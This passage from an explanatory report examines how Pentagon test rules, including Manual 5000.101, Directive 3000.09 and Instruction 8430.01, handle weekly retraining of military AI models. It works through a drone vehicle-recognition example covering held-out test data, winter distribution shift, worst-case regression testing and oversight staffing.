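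The list also allows developers to repeat the training until a model reaches the required performance, which could make matters worse. Suppose a pipeline's models all fall just short of the requirement, and each has a 10 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If the developers train up to ten models, they have about a 65 percent chance of getting a pass. The manual sets no limit on attempts.

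### Test footage that developers never see

The manual's main protection against a model passing by luck is a test that developers cannot prepare for. The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second, which comes from the same source, to tune the settings. Developers and testers share the third, which is used to measure the finished model's performance. Testers keep the fourth, called the independent test dataset, to themselves.

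A model that passed the shared test by luck would have about a 10 percent chance of passing a second, independent test that was equally hard. But a weekly pipeline produces 52 candidates a year. If all of them fell just short of the required standard but passed the shared test, about five would also pass the independent one.

The Department of Defense manual requires the independent dataset to represent operational conditions and include examples that differ from the training data. For the vehicle model, the dataset could contain July footage along with snow, fog and frames from a new camera. This tests the model on both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which is stricter than only scoring it on held-out training footage.

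The manual does not state how many shifted examples the dataset needs or require a separate score for them, and the test result can depend heavily on both. The shadow model from the earlier example labels 98 percent of vehicles correctly in July and 60 percent under a gray winter sky. If 2 percent of the test frames come from those winter conditions, it scores 97.2 percent overall and passes a 95 percent requirement. If 20 percent do, it scores 90.4 percent and fails. Testers who set a separate winter threshold above 60 percent would reject it in both cases.

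Testers must define what makes a test adequate, and the manual suggests two measures. One is how much the test data differ from the training data. The other is whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test data. The second measure would reveal, for example, that a dataset includes plenty of ambulances and snow but no ambulances in snow. Programs choose their own minimum values for both measures.

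The test data may be real, synthetic or a mixture. Synthetic snow would let the team test a winter model before the first winter, but the simulation might leave out whatever causes the model's errors in real snow. The manual also describes a dataset that grows over time. To keep scores comparable, testers would need to run the last fully tested model on the new frames too.

Separate survivability tests must include attempts to deceive the model and corrupt its data. Passing one such test is weak protection for a pipeline that takes in battlefield footage every week, because an enemy can try something different the next week. The program manager must therefore also have a strategy for keeping harmful input data from changing the model's behavior.

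### Who decides when to test again

The manual leaves the decision about retesting mainly to the program. The program manager must set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and what regression testing follows. Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything.

These duties prevent a program from ignoring retraining, but two programs could meet them very differently. One might order new operational tests whenever a retrained vehicle-recognition model changes its answer on more than 2 percent of stored frames. Another might order them only when the team adds a new type of vehicle or a new sensor. In a year of weekly retraining without new vehicles or sensors, the first program might run several operational tests and the second would run none. The Pentagon's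 operational test office reviews the test documents of programs on its oversight list and could object to a weak trigger in them, but the manual sets no general threshold for it to cite.

Each retrained model may also be converted before it reaches the drone, for example to make it small enough for the onboard computer. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of this conversion. A weekly check should therefore use the file that the drone will run, since testing the original weights could miss an error that the conversion introduced.

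Testers must also support ways to monitor a fielded system and deal with bad performance, such as returning to an earlier version. The team has to keep the old weights to do this, since rerunning the training may not reproduce the same behavior. Someone also has to notice the problem first. If analysts check the drones' labels once a week, a bad model could be in use for most of that week.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the vehicle model does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Its provisions on retraining therefore do not apply to the XQ-58's networks, which were trained with reinforcement learning, and would not apply to a language model that summarizes intelligence reports. Other test rules still apply to such systems.

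The Pentagon does not appear to have changed these provisions. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense), still showed the manual's original date and no amendment.

### Worst cases that an average hides

Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is more useful than the manual on the difference between average and worst-case performance. It warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Average performance often describes a model poorly, because its errors may follow no predictable pattern.

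For systems that continue to learn during use, the guidebook therefore recommends regression tests of both average and worst-case performance. The same advice makes sense for weekly retraining. Suppose the drone team has 10,000 stored frames, and 50 of them show ambulances in snow. The old model labels 95 percent of all the frames correctly, including 45 of those 50. The new model labels only 20 of the 50 correctly but gets 75 more of the other frames right, so its overall accuracy is 95.5 percent. It would pass a regression test that compares only averages, even though it mislabels 30 of the 50 frames showing ambulances in snow.

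Standard test design can also miss such failures. Testers usually cannot try every condition, so they test selected points and estimate what happens in between. If the model is 96 percent accurate from 1,000 feet and 92 percent from 3,000 feet, they might expect about 94 percent from 2,000 feet. Such estimates are often reasonable for an aircraft's speed or fuel use, and physics explains the main exceptions, such as sudden changes near the speed of sound. But no comparable theory predicts where a neural network will fail. From 2,000 feet, the vehicles might appear at a size that was rare in training, and accuracy could be 60 percent.

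The guidebook suggests searching for failures instead of sampling conditions evenly. In a sequential search, the result of each test determines the next one. If the model mislabels a truck in light fog, testers might try slightly thicker fog, then the same fog with a different truck. Software can automate the search, but it needs a simulated environment that testers have checked against reality. Repeating the search for each retrained model matters because the new model may fail under different conditions, which testers would miss if they reran only the tests the previous model failed.

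This guidance also does not specify how many retrainings to sample. It leaves fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no replacement for it.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Stricter rules apply if a model is part of an autonomous weapon, one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The vehicle model is not part of such a weapon while it only labels frames for analysts. It would be if a drone, without waiting for an operator, attacked vehicles that the model had labeled as tanks.

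Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires two senior reviews for such weapons. According to the department's guidebook, the first takes place before formal development begins. Reviewers check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that there are plans to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. In the second review, before fielding, reviewers check whether the testing was adequate and complete.

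Neither review can cover a model that does not exist yet, so the directive also requires new testing if the way the weapon operates changes later, for example because of machine learning. This duty is firmer than the triggers that programs write for themselves, but officials still have to judge whether retraining counts as such a change. Retraining changes nearly all of a model's weights, but the weapon may have the same purpose and follow the same rules as before. For a model that chooses targets, it is safer to count retraining as a change, because two models with the same function and average accuracy can mistake different vehicles for tanks.

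The directive dates from January 2023. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, an official list with entries up to June 2026, shows no changes to it.

### What continuous authorization establishes

Cybersecurity is where the Pentagon comes closest to approving a process only once. Its continuous authorization to operate lets an approved software factory release updates. *DoW Instruction 8430.01, Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), in effect since September 8, expands on the evidence behind this arrangement.

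Software factories must produce evidence that computers can check. The evidence includes a list of the software's components, a record of how the factory built it, the results of security scans and data on how well the system is running. Officials who authorize software elsewhere in the department must accept this evidence instead of repeating the assessment.

In the drone example, the evidence could show that Monday's weights came from the approved pipeline, that nobody altered the file afterwards, and that the libraries contain no known security flaws. These checks matter because an enemy who could replace the file could make every tank disappear from the drones' reports. But the evidence would be the same for the shape model and the shadow model, because they have the same code, libraries and build process.

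Approving the process works for cybersecurity because much of what the approval certifies is part of the process, such as who can change the code and how the factory checks for tampering. Those controls stay in place from one release to the next. Accuracy in winter conditions, however, is a property of each trained model and can change with every retraining.

### The 2026 rules for faster software

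The same instruction sets rules for testing software in general. Programs should treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates" and automate as much of it as they can, so that developers get results with every code change. This is sensible for ordinary software but fits retraining badly, because the drone team can replace the whole model every Sunday without changing any code. A system that starts tests only after code changes would not test the new model, so the team would have to make new weights start the tests too.

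A separate paragraph on reliable AI is more helpful. It requires the responsible part of the department to assess each AI capability's risks, define measurable benchmarks, verify satisfactory results before deployment, and monitor the benchmarks continuously during use. The instruction does not define deployment. If every Monday's model counts as a new deployment, the team has to check each one against the benchmarks before release, which amounts to an acceptance gate. If deployment means only the first release, later models need monitoring but no check beforehand. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because with monitoring alone the team would find a bad model only once soldiers were using it.

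Programs also have considerable freedom in choosing benchmarks. They must follow department policy and relevant industry standards, but the instruction does not specifically require a test under distribution shift. A benchmark based on held-out July footage would catch a training run that failed outright, but the shadow model would pass.

Even a well-chosen technical benchmark may not measure what users need. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical performance may not correspond directly to operational performance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames show a tank. The old model finds 90 of them and raises 100 false alarms, and the retrained model finds 95 and raises 200. The retrained model scores better on the share of tanks found, but analysts now have to review 295 alerts instead of 190, and only about a third are real, compared with almost half before. If they can review only 200 alerts,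 they may find fewer tanks than with the old model.

This caution matters more now because the Department of War instruction directs operational testers to accept automated results as evidence if they are realistic enough. When models are updated weekly, automation may be the only practical way to test every one. Testers still have to show that a score on stored footage predicts how the whole system, including its users, will perform, and they have to check this again when conditions change.

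The newer instruction cites the Pentagon's general rules for operational testing and its manual on testing software, but not its AI manual, Manual 5000.101. The instruction does not repeal the AI manual, which applies to AI systems whatever their acquisition route. But program staff who read only the instruction could overlook the manual's requirements to withhold test data and plan for retraining.

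### Commercial models within 30 days

Officials want faster updates because threats change quickly and rival countries are investing heavily in military AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the strategy calls for a "wartime footing" and sets new timelines for AI development.

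The Pentagon aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but the leading ones are generative, so Manual 5000.101 does not cover them. Its AI test rules are therefore least developed for the models with the shortest deadline. Testers would also have to spend part of the 30 days searching for new failures, because the jailbreak experiments showed that a new pretraining run changes many of the prompts that succeed.

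By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, including Maven, which finds and identifies objects in images and video much as the vehicle model does. If one in ten of these systems were retrained weekly, there would be about 2,000 new models a year. Running a full six-week test campaign on each would add up to more than 200 years of testing, so most checks on such updates would have to be short and automated.

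Someone must then decide what the automated checks should contain. Manual 5000.101 makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI. This office also oversees the Pentagon's Responsible AI policy, which is meant to ensure that systems are safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the unit overseeing responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. Officials thought the unit was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

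GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Four of the 10 had not identified operational risks. The sample is too small to represent the whole department, and the survey took place in the summer of 2025, a year before the new instruction required monitoring. Even so, the answers are a reason to be cautious about any scheme that tests updates lightly and relies on monitoring to detect bad ones.

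GAO recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs and define the role of the council that discusses responsible AI across the department. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, EconoTimes reports, and officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped with problems they faced during that time. The department agreed with both recommendations. More staff and regular meetings would make it easier for programs to agree on a retesting threshold, though neither recommendation would set one.

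### A mixture of the two approaches

| Rule | What it applies to | What it requires after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | AI systems, mainly those trained on labeled examples | The tests in the program's plan, and new operational tests if a trigger applies |
| 2025 guidebook | Developmental testing of AI | Nothing binding, but it advises regression tests of average and worst-case performance |
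| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | New tests if the way the weapon operates changes |
| Continuous authorization | Cybersecurity of a software factory | No new security authorization, but continued monitoring |
| Instruction 8430.01 | Software in general, including AI | A benchmark check before deployment, and monitoring during use |

The Pentagon certifies the process for cybersecurity and tests models for performance, but it does not require the same depth of testing for every model. The closest match is an acceptance gate that each program designs itself. A medical change control plan also relies on such a gate, but the manufacturer sets the thresholds in advance and a regulator approves them. The Pentagon's rules would support a military program that wrote equally precise thresholds into its test strategy, but they do not require it to do so.

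A careful program would test each Monday's file for the vehicle model on withheld footage, with separate thresholds for snow and for ambulances, and order new flights whenever the model's outputs changed too much. A less careful program might check average accuracy on a mostly sunny dataset and order new flights only after adding a sensor. Both could probably show that they had followed the rules, but only the first would be likely to stop the shadow model before winter.
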